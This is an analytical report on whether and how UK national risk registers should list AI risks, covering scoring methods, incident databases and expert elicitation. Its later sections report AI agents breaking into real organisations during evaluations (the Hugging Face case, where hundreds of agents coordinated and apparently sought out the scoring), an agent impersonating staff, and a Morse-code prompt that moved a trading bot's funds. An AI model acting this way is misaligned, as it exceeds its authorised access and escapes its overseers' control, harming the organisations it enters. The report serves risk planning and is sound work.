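Officials describe each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of it once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This keeps planning proportionate. But it also means officials make an important judgement about likelihood before the department formally estimates it. The Cabinet Office gives no cut-off for deciding which extremes to exclude.

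Assessors have much less evidence to consult for AI than for floods, where they can use records of past water levels. One assessor might think the worst plausible case is a gang using a model to break into a single group of hospitals. Another might choose AI agents that spread through the health service and keep returning after staff remove them. If the first assessor writes the scenario, they will leave out the second case as an unlikely extreme, and later readers of the scores will not know that anyone considered it.

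The choice of scenario mattered greatly in the COVID-19 pandemic. Hallett's first report concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned more for coping with illness and deaths than for stopping the disease from spreading. She recommended that the government move from single worst-case scenarios to a wider range, and she wanted assessors to examine how risks combine and how long-term risks interact with sudden ones.

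The Cabinet Office now acknowledges that the old pandemic scenario was based on influenza, and says that planning has since widened to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) emphasises "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. In this scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

Pandemics were on the register before COVID-19, so an entry does not guarantee useful preparation. RUSI's *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, a defence think tank's commentary on the December 2020 edition, argued that the register should be more than a list of bad things that can happen, and needed a better system for anticipating them. An AI entry with a single narrow scenario, such as data theft, could leave planners about as badly prepared as they were for a coronavirus.

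However, Disease X shows that officials can write a scenario for a cause they cannot specify. They set the features that planners need, such as how many people fall ill, and leave the biology open. An AI scenario could likewise set how many services fail, for how long, and how hard it is to remove the intruder, without naming a model or predicting how it works. So uncertainty about exactly what a future system will do is a poor reason to have no scenario.

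### Two years, five years and five bands

The government estimates the chance that each scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, which change faster. It then assigns each estimate to one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and over 25%.

The Cabinet Office wants readers to be able to compare all the scores, but the two periods make this harder. A steady 2% chance per year comes to about 4% over two years and nearly 10% over five, so the same risk would score 3 if officials classed it as malicious and 4 if they classed it as an accident.

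AI fits this division badly. Criminals who use a model to attack a hospital are plainly malicious. If an AI agent breaks into the hospital while carrying out a harmless task, nobody intended the harm, so officials would presumably treat it as an accident and look five years ahead. Yet the reason for the shorter period also applies to AI, because the systems change quickly. A five-year estimate made in July 2026 has to allow for whatever models exist in 2031.

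A two-year period would make the estimate easier, but it could miss a danger that is small but growing. In a hypothetical case where the chance of a serious incident is 0.5% in the first year and doubles every year, the total is about 1.5% over two years and about 15% over five. A department that used the shorter period would give the risk a middling score, and might start preparing only when the chance was several times higher.

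The scoring method also depends on the class of risk. For malicious risks, officials weigh the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. For other risks, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. The first method suits criminals with AI tools, since a better model raises their capability. If an AI agent attacked without being told to, an assessor using the first method would have to decide what "intent" means, and one using the second would need data that hardly exist.

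Each likelihood band covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below, so an assessor doesn't have to choose between 6% and 20%. The lowest band has no minimum, so a low score need not keep a risk off the register. For example, the UK government lists a national power outage even though it rates the likelihood as low. The Cabinet Office also gives scores a confidence rating and draws lines on its chart to show the uncertainty. A department could therefore list an AI risk while admitting that it knows little about the probability.

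### What the expert panels review

Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the assessments. The Cabinet Office drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data for the full assessment it finished in autumn 2022.

The 2023 methodology gives the experts five tasks: adding to or refining the department's submission, identifying uncertainty, helping to resolve inconsistent impact scores, improving the department's explanation of the impact, and pointing out long-term trends that form the background to the risk. All five concern a risk that a department has already submitted. A panel on cyber attacks may notice and correct a department's underestimate of what AI can do for attackers. But a panel has nothing to correct if no department has submitted a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. Outside experts have the most influence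 on the list at the start, when officials gather candidates and experts can suggest such a risk.

### The July 2026 edition

The government's latest register, published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, or 95 in all. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the country has become, because it also depends on how much the government is willing to publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) noted that the count rose from 38 in 2020 to 89 in 2023. The 2023 edition included many risks that had previously appeared only in the classified assessment.

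According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, seven of the risks in the 2026 edition are new. The announcement and the government's guide between them name eight additions, so officials presumably counted one as a variant of another:

- interference in the democratic process
- cyber attacks on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
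- cyber attacks on water infrastructure
- cyber attacks on police systems
- "digital resilience failure", a widespread breakdown of the technology on which services depend
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Officials also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies, explaining that the country now relies less on Russian gas. A reader can check that reason and could argue for restoring the risk if the reliance returned. The announcement includes no such explanation for risks that officials considered but decided not to add.

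None of the risks in the guide starts with an AI system. Instead, the UK government says it monitors how AI affects the risks on the register. It gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. The classified assessment may still include risks that start with an AI system, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

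Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the chance of each of the three new cyber attacks at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate". For the attack on data centres, that means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The percentages are more reliable than the verbal labels, because the magazine reports the label "highly unlikely" for this band, while the guide describes a pandemic in the same band as having a "high" likelihood.

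A moderate event on this scale falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. An AI incident could therefore be too small for a developer to track but still belong on the national register. Officials who assume that developers' lists cover the serious AI risks will miss those that fall between the two thresholds.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the entry for digital failure gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges may cover more than one version of the event. Even so, officials listed a risk they were very unsure about, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why AI has no separate entry.

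Many of the changes followed actual events. Officials based the digital entry on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 and the water entry on reported attacks on water companies. They also updated the power-outage entry after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Two days after the register came out, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later admitted that its own models had carried it out, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The assessment relies mainly on past events, and this one became public too late to be included.

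### AI as a chronic risk

The government's main decision about AI was to classify it as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. An acute risk, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. Governments deal with chronic risks by changing policy, strategy or operations. The Cabinet Office notes that the two kinds of risk differ mostly in the response, and that chronic risks do not always develop slowly.

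Chronic risks can be as harmful as acute ones. The 2020 register included serious and organised crime, which costs the United Kingdom at least £37 billion a year. The 2023 register left it out because officials had reclassified it as chronic and the 2022 assessment no longer covered chronic risks. Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, another chronic risk, kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the United Kingdom.

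AI first appeared in the same 2023 edition. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) observed that the government mentioned disinformation and harm to the economy but gave no detailed assessment of how AI might threaten the country. According to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a committee of the National Security Council to follow the risk. Jones later presented the 2026 register to Parliament as a minister, and it still listed AI as a chronic risk.

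The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, assesses AI more fully, in an entry on its "use and capability". The entry belongs to a technology group that also includes cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of a few technology companies, and end-to-end encryption. Each entry summarises the current position, describes possible futures, and identifies links to other chronic and acute risks.

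The analysis also includes a worked example of how chronic risks can combine. In it, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms try to hire more people to defend their networks, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms exposed. An assessor who looked at AI and the labour market separately would probably miss this combined risk.

Officials chose the 26 chronic risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. They then gathered literature, held workshops about the future for risks that existing scenarios did not cover, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They did not use the usual scores for probability and impact because they considered them less effective for systemic, persistent risks. Omitting the scores is reasonable for a danger with no clear beginning or end, but it means that AI does not appear on the chart planners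 use to compare emergencies.

The published method has no inclusion test like those of OpenAI and Meta, and no list of rejected candidates. One of the 26 risks, end-to-end encryption, has no assessment yet because the government is still reviewing its effects. Officials were evidently willing to list a risk before they had finished analysing it. OpenAI's research categories work similarly, and officials could do the same for an acute AI risk.

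The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. This could leave the AI assessment in place for four years, which is a long time for AI. Updates to the register partly make up for this, because its owners must show each time how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse.

### The case for leaving AI where it is

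Emergency planners mostly deal with consequences. If a water company's pumps stop, its customers need tankers and bottled water whether the attacker wrote the malicious software or asked a model to write it. The register already covers attacks on water, data centres and police systems, as well as a large digital failure. Under the Cabinet Office's rule, AI needs another scenario only if it substantially changes the impacts or the planning. Most criminal uses of AI may change only how often the existing emergencies happen.

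There is some evidence that AI aggravates existing cyber risks. The National Cyber Security Centre received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The count depends on victims noticing that an attacker used AI and reporting it, so part of the rise may reflect greater awareness. Still, one would expect an aggravating factor to increase ordinary attacks, and the right response is to raise the likelihood in the entries for those attacks.

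The duty on risk owners may also achieve more than a separate entry would, because it requires the people responsible for water, electricity and health to think about AI in their own plans. If AI had its own entry, owned by DSIT, some of them might conclude that it was no longer their responsibility.

In the February 2026 answer mentioned earlier, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis also said that DSIT keeps a separate AI risk register. He said it covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

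This last argument is weaker than the others. Jarvis gave no scenario, likelihood or planned response from DSIT's register. The national register exists so that businesses, councils and charities can plan, and a hospital cannot prepare for a scenario it has not seen. His answer shows that the government recognises the risk, but not that those who would face its consequences are any better prepared.

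### The case for an acute entry

The government lists AI as a chronic risk, but it could also list an acute AI risk, as it does for several other dangers. "Changes in the nature of terrorism" is a chronic risk, and terrorist attacks have their own acute entries. The register treats cyber threats and cyber attacks, climate change and heatwaves, and hostile states and the attacks they might make in the same way. In each case the chronic entry describes a trend, and the acute entry describes an event that people can rehearse for. AI has an entry for the trend, but AI-related events are scattered among risks with other names.

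The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, has concentrated on such events. In September 2025 it published a report on how well prepared the country is for AI-related security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the Centre's concern that the risk of major incidents, such as disrupted infrastructure or malicious misuse, grows as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used. Those incidents are emergencies, and a policy for gradual change does not set out how to respond in the first hours.

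Under the Cabinet Office's test, whether an AI risk needs a separate entry depends on whether it has different impacts or requires different planning. Suppose that copies of an AI agent, running on rented computers in several countries, keep breaking into hospital networks. Staff restore their records from backups, as they would after any attack, but the agents get in again by another route the same evening. Somebody has to identify the model, persuade its developer to cut off access, and get the companies renting out the computers to shut them down.

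If the developer cannot tell the rogue agents from its customers' agents, ministers may have to decide whether to ask it to suspend the whole service, which other hospitals may rely on to schedule operations. If the agents are running on a model that anyone can download, the developer may have nothing to switch off. A ransomware plan is unlikely to specify who makes these decisions or which foreign companies to contact. This scenario would therefore pass the test for different planning, even if the immediate harm were the same as in an ordinary cyber attack.

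One objection is that officials have no sound basis for scoring such an event. Scoring it would be difficult, but the register allows for uncertainty through wide bands, confidence ratings and, in at least one new entry, a very broad range. A stronger objection is that a single vivid AI scenario could mislead planners, as the influenza scenario did. The government could reduce that danger by using two or three linked scenarios, for example one in which the developer can stop the agents and another in which it cannot.

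On this reasoning, loss of control deserves its own entry as an acute risk, because agents that nobody is directing or can readily stop require decisions that the existing entries do not cover. Most criminal misuse does not need a new entry. For example, a gang's use of a model to write ransomware belongs under cyber attacks, with a higher likelihood than before.

Ministers have since moved partly in this direction. In a speech later in 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced work to prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous agents (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns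 the world is at an AI tipping point*). If agents need special preparation, it is hard to argue that planning for them is the same as planning for other cyber attacks.

These statements are not commitments to change the register. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that Narayan's announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. An acute-risk entry in the register would at least give the work an owner, a scenario and a place in the regular updates.

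### Inclusion by law, and two other national methods

In the United States, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously harm civilisation across the world, including threats from emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND published an assessment for them in 2024 that covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

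RAND considered AI both as a possible cause of catastrophe and as something that could worsen other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, whereas a British official deciding whether AI belongs in the acute register has to choose between the two. A legal duty also prevents a department from avoiding the subject because nobody wants to take responsibility for it or because the probabilities are too uncertain.

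One disadvantage is the high threshold. An attack that closed every hospital in one state for a week would be a national emergency, but it would fall below the threshold because it would not set back civilisation. Another is the slow timetable, as the Act calls for a new report only every ten years, which suits supervolcanoes much better than AI. The assessment is also not a register, so it can include a risk without anyone having to maintain a plan for it.

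Switzerland and the Netherlands separate tasks that British departments combine. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection keeps a broad catalogue of hazards and selects some for detailed analysis (44 in its 2020 report). This lets officials record an AI hazard before anyone can score it, and readers can see which hazards were not selected. A network of research institutes and other expert bodies developed and assessed the scenarios for the 2022 Dutch national risk analysis. Researchers will not have to pay for the preparations, so they have less reason than a department to leave out a risk that would be expensive to prepare for.

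## What past incidents can and cannot show

Many changes to Britain's 2026 register followed events that had already happened. In the United States, federal rules require local governments to study past events when they plan for disasters. These rules work well for floods, for reasons that help explain why AI incidents are much harder to learn from.

### What FEMA requires of local plans

To qualify for some kinds of disaster aid, a town or county needs a hazard mitigation plan that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has approved. It must update the plan every five years, according to FEMA's *State Resources*. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plan to describe the natural hazards that can affect the area and include information on previous events and the probability of future ones.

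FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* requires planners to give the history of each hazard, including at least any state or federal major disaster declarations since the plan's last update. If a hazard has caused no events, they must say so, which lets readers distinguish a hazard with no past events from one whose history nobody checked. They must also define any words they use for probability. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Handbook* (2025) suggests, for example, that "highly likely" could mean once every 1 to 10 years.

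Planners who leave out a hazard commonly recognised in their area must explain why by demonstrating a lack of risk. FEMA also tells them to explain leaving out a hazard that was in their previous plan or that the state has identified for their area. FEMA's review form covers such omissions (FEMA, 2025). On the copy for Littleton, Massachusetts, the requirement is marked as met, with a reference to 46 pages of the town's plan.

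This is a good rule because anyone who wants a shorter list has to justify it. Its weakness is the phrase "commonly recognised". Few people recognise a new hazard at first, so planners can omit it without explanation. The rule also covers only natural hazards. Communities may add cyberattacks and industrial accidents, but FEMA does not review those parts of a plan. A county could therefore leave out every AI risk without giving a reason.

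### Why the method works for floods

A river gauge records high water whether or not the press reports it. A town also knows how many years its gauge has been running, so it can turn a count of floods into a yearly rate.

FEMA warns planners not to estimate a hazard's yearly probability by simply dividing the number of events by the number of years. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a town has a 61% chance of having no such flood in 50 years, a 31% chance of having one, and a 9% chance of having more. Simple division would put the yearly probability at zero in the first case, 2% in the second and at least 4% in the third, although the true figure is 1% in all of them. Engineers can do better by fitting a curve to each year's highest water level, since ordinary floods contain information about extreme ones.

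The past is also a fair guide to a river because rivers usually change slowly and in ways that engineers understand. If a developer paves the fields upstream, rain will run off faster, and an engineer can estimate how much higher the water will rise. FEMA requires planners to allow for such changes, including changes in the climate.

### How two databases collect AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to accept. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The editors do not wait for a court to settle the facts, and many of the database's titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly." The editors normally file articles about the same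 event under one incident number.

An incident also has to be an event. Within two years of the database's launch, the editors had a backlog of submissions that did not meet their definition of an incident. McGregor and colleagues call these submissions "issues". A gradual loss of skill among theatre staff would be hard to enter in the database because it has no specific date.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software also summarises and labels each event.

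The OECD's *Name it to tame it* separates events by whether harm has occurred. An event is an "AI incident" if the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and an "AI hazard" if the harm is only potential. ISO/IEC defines a hazard differently, as a source of potential harm rather than an event. A near miss, such as a failed attack, can be an incident in the AI Incident Database but would normally be a hazard in the OECD's database.

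In practice, the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, labels a mixture of things as hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany, limits on new data centres in Norway, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The software's output can also be inconsistent. Its summary of a police warning in Hyderabad mentions significant financial fraud by hackers using AI agents, but its explanation of the label is that no harm has occurred. An assessor can find candidate risks in the monitor, but should read the underlying articles before relying on a label.

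By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828. The OECD monitor contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,300 more than in mid-September. The OECD total is about ten times larger because the database depends on editors, while the monitor uses software that also counts potential harm.

### Why a count is not a rate

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. The count depends partly on who reports incidents, which incidents get publicity, and how much people use AI, so its growth doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous at the same rate.

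Reporting to the database is voluntary. A bank that loses money to a scammer using a copied voice may prefer to keep quiet, while a politician shown in a fake video has good reason to complain publicly. The database's editors may also miss incidents covered only in a small country's newspapers or in a language they don't read.

The editors' own research can have a large effect on what the database records. In its quarterly *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of manipulated videos around an election there, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

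The date of an entry also may not show when the incident happened. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, while several late July cases involving AI agents missed the cutoff and went into the next batch. Counts for past years can also change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

An assessor has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use to get a rate. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has a figure for AI use equivalent to passenger miles. Developers can count their own customers' requests, but they cannot see how people use downloaded models.

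Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and 50 million in the next, and reported incidents rise from 100 to 200. The number of reports per million tasks then falls by 60%, from 10 to 4, even though the total doubles.

The true rate could have moved either way. If people reported one incident in ten in the first year, there were really 1,000 incidents, or 100 per million tasks. The second year then depends on how reporting changed:

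| Share of incidents reported in year two | Actual incidents | Incidents per million tasks | Change in the rate from year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 20 | Down 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 40 | Down 60% |
| 1 in 40 | 8,000 | 160 | Up 60% |

Someone who knows only that reports doubled cannot tell which row is right.

The OECD offers one adjustment, noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But this compares incidents with news coverage instead of AI use, so the share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI had become no safer.

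A falling rate is not always reassuring either. In the middle row of the table, each task has become safer, but police, regulators and hospitals have twice as many incidents to deal with. A hospital deciding whether to buy an agent needs the rate per task, while a ministry planning its emergency staff needs the total.

Some uses of the databases don't require a rate. In May 2026, according to a title in Atherton's list, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. This closely resembles the risk that hidden instructions could make the hospital's payment agent pay a thief. One well-documented case is enough to show that such an attack can happen, and it should persuade a finance director who thought it far-fetched.

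### Why past rates go out of date

Even a perfectly accurate incident rate describes only the systems that produced it. Suppose the hospital's agent paid 20,000 invoices last year and paid four of them twice, a rate of one in 5,000. The agent's supplier then installs a more capable model, and the hospital lets the agent approve new suppliers as well as pay existing ones. The new model may make fewer duplicate payments, but a fraudster can now try to persuade it to approve a company that does not exist. Last year's record contains no such frauds because the agent could not approve suppliers then, so it is no evidence about how often they will occur.

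A new AI model makes records of past incidents less reliable as a guide to risk. Engineers know how to correct old flood records after the fields above a town are paved, but there is no comparable correction for a new model. Ziosi and colleagues note that rapid technological change has left frontier AI without a stable scientific consensus, and that most standards for managing AI risk predate such general systems.

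The average number of past incidents can mislead when use is growing, even if the systems stay the same. If the number of agents doubles every year and each is as likely as before to cause an incident, a country might have 10 incidents in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. A planner who used the average would prepare for about 23 incidents in the fourth year, but the country should expect 80.

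Past incidents also change what people do. After a theft, a bank may block the trick that was used, and criminals will look for another. The rate for that trick then falls, perhaps to zero, while total theft stays the same.

An organisation can keep its own records useful by noting the model version, the agent's permissions and the number of tasks alongside each incident. The hospital could then calculate a separate incident rate for the period since the last major change. That period will often be too short to reveal rare failures, but the rate will describe the agent the hospital is using.

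### How far near misses help

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because a control worked. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including discovering new risks and evaluating safeguards. Near misses are particularly good for evaluating safeguards. If the payment agent tries to send £50,000 to a stranger and the bank refuses, the hospital learns that the agent can be fooled and that the bank's limit works.

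The hospital can sometimes estimate the number of thefts from the near misses. Suppose it tests its staff with fake requests to change a supplier's bank details, and they catch 49 out of 50. If they also catch 98 real attempts in a year, about two others probably succeeded. But this assumes real attempts are no harder to spot than the fake ones. If criminals start using better copies of suppliers' voices, staff may catch fewer attempts, and near misses will fall while thefts rise.

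The calculation also works only for thefts that follow the same path. Ninety-eight blocked payments provide very little evidence about whether an agent could shut down the hospital's network, because different controls would have to fail.

People have to agree on what counts as a near miss, too. The OECD monitor includes a law professor whose AI assistant accidentally deleted a year's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The monitor labels this an incident because the deletion itself was harm, but a university that counted only permanent losses would record a near miss. Careful organisations will also notice more near misses than careless ones, so a regulator that punished organisations for high numbers would encourage them to stop looking.

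An incident reporting system that relied on victims would miss many of the most informative cases. A hospital that repels an attack may not know that an AI agent was responsible, while the agent's developer has a much better chance of finding out from its logs. According to ITPro, the British government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not to AI companies.

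### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 involved AI agents getting into systems that they had no authorisation to enter.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. ITPro reports that they gained access to a database that Hugging Face uses in its live service. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

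Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in Australia in June. The OECD reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded by announcing an AI safety regulator, which will require companies to report incidents quickly.

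An incident database can count the Hugging Face attack as one event, even though about 700 agents took part. The share that took part, about 700 of 1,200, is relevant to how often agents join an unauthorised attack, but the agents were communicating with one another, so they were not 700 independent cases. Neither figure gives a rate for agents in general, because the public does not know how many similar evaluations ended without an attack.

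### A test failure, a breach or a loss of control

Which entry these cases support depends on how an assessor describes them. There are at least three reasonable descriptions:

| Description | What went wrong | Entry it supports | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failure | The test environment let agents reach real systems | Unsafe testing of AI systems | The developer |
| Security breach | An intruder got past an organisation's defences | Cyberattack | The organisation under attack |
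| Loss of control | Agents did something nobody had authorised, and people had no ready way to stop them | Loss of control | The developer and the government |

The Anthropic breaches look most like test failures, since the company described the evaluations as misconfigured. If a tester tells a model to attack a practice target but mistakenly connects it to a real one, the model may be doing what it was told in the wrong place. The remedy is to check the connections before each test. The label "test failure" would fit less well if a model kept attacking despite clear signs that its target was real, because better test settings would not correct that behaviour.

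All three cases were security breaches for the organisations that the agents entered. Hugging Face had to close the route into its database whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent. A hospital should therefore use these cases when it reviews its existing entry on cyberattacks. The Australian case is the most relevant because it involved a public health body that did not develop or host AI, which shows that organisations outside the AI industry can also become targets.

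The Hugging Face case is the strongest candidate for a small instance of loss of control. OpenAI had not authorised an attack on another company or approved the way its agents were communicating. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so it could not have deliberately stopped the attack.

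The argument against this description is that OpenAI acted to contain the agents once it had identified them, so it apparently still had a way to regain control. The case falls short of a full loss of control, but it is evidence about how one could begin. Testing and monitoring both failed, and those are the failures to look for under Meta's entry for loss of control.

The Australian case is harder to classify. The OECD calls the agent "rogue", but the word does not establish what instructions it had. The case would be evidence of misuse if a user had told the agent to break into the website, and evidence for an entry on loss of control if the agent had broken in while doing a harmless task. An assessor should find out which happened before citing the case for either.

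One incident can properly support entries on several registers. OpenAI could use the Hugging Face attack to justify an entry on unsafe testing, Hugging Face could use it to justify one on cyberattacks, and a government could use it to justify one on loss of control. But it would be a mistake for a single register to list the attack under all three headings and then count it as three incidents.

The cases are also much stronger evidence of plausibility than of severity. They make it very hard to argue that an AI agent breaking into a real organisation on its own is implausible, which is a good reason to reopen any decision that relied on that argument. However, none of the three is known to have caused harm close to the thousands of deaths mentioned in OpenAI's inclusion test.

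Assessors also cannot assume that tighter procedures at the largest developers ended the problem. In late October 2026, AI agents attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. According to the AI Incident Database, Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, was running the agents in an evaluation and said they were publicly available frontier models. A register entry on unsafe testing that covered only developers and their unreleased models would have missed this case.

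## How expert judgement decides what is listed

Incident records cover only past events and contain very little on many AI risks, so assessors have to rely on experts for those risks. Which risks they list then depends on whom they ask, what they ask for and how they combine the answers.

### Three jobs for experts

Experts can suggest risks that nobody has listed, judge whether a candidate meets a test for inclusion, or estimate how likely or severe it is. At the hospital, a theatre nurse might suggest the risk that staff forget how to schedule operations by hand. A security specialist could judge whether AI-assisted break-ins need different controls from ordinary ones. Someone with data on past attacks could estimate how often an attack would close the hospital for a week.

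Someone good at one of these jobs may be bad at the others. The nurse may not know how to put a probability on her worry, and the analyst with the data may never have seen a theatre schedule. Problems arise when an organisation asks experts one question and treats their answer as if it settled another. For example, a panel that only scores a finished list has not agreed that the list is complete. Britain's expert panels are in this position because they review risks that departments have already submitted.

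### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to ask 272 experts about AI risks. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add written reasons. In October they saw charts of the group's ratings and the unsigned reasons, and could change their answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. No senior figure could dominate the discussion, because the experts never met.

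Delphi is well suited to judging whether a risk meets a test. It can handle a large panel, and the experts' written reasons help to show whether they disagree about the risk or about what the test means. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness*, a medical study that used a rival method, criticises Delphi for removing uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. That criticism is fair for some Delphi studies, but Saeri and colleagues did not require agreement, and they published the spread of views on severity.

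The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi that adds a discussion. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the material and privately makes a first estimate.
2. Discuss: the group sees the combined results and talks about the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

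According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the experts' discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, let them share evidence and encourage critical thinking. They do not have to reach a consensus.

For numerical questions, experts using IDEA give four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This format reduces overconfidence but takes a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 such answers from each expert. The researchers reduced the work by skipping any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

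IDEA can also be used to nominate risks. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, asked 33 people for issues that could arise when armed forces use AI to enhance human performance. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 62 issues. Each participant privately gave every issue a score from 0 to 1,000 that combined plausibility, novelty and impact, with no ties allowed. The organisers rescaled the scores so that generous and strict scorers counted equally, and a workshop then produced the final list of 12. Anyone using this procedure for a risk register should leave novelty out of the score, because a serious risk belongs on the register even if it is well known.

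Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. The organisers test this with calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts do not know the answers, but the organisers do or will soon learn them. As *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains, each expert usually gives three figures: a median, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

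The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. The first measures statistical accuracy. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside the expert's ranges, half of them on each side of the median. The second measures informativeness and rewards narrow ranges, because a range of zero to a billion attacks a year on a hospital would always contain the true answer but would be useless. The organisers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts below an accuracy threshold get no weight, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century*.

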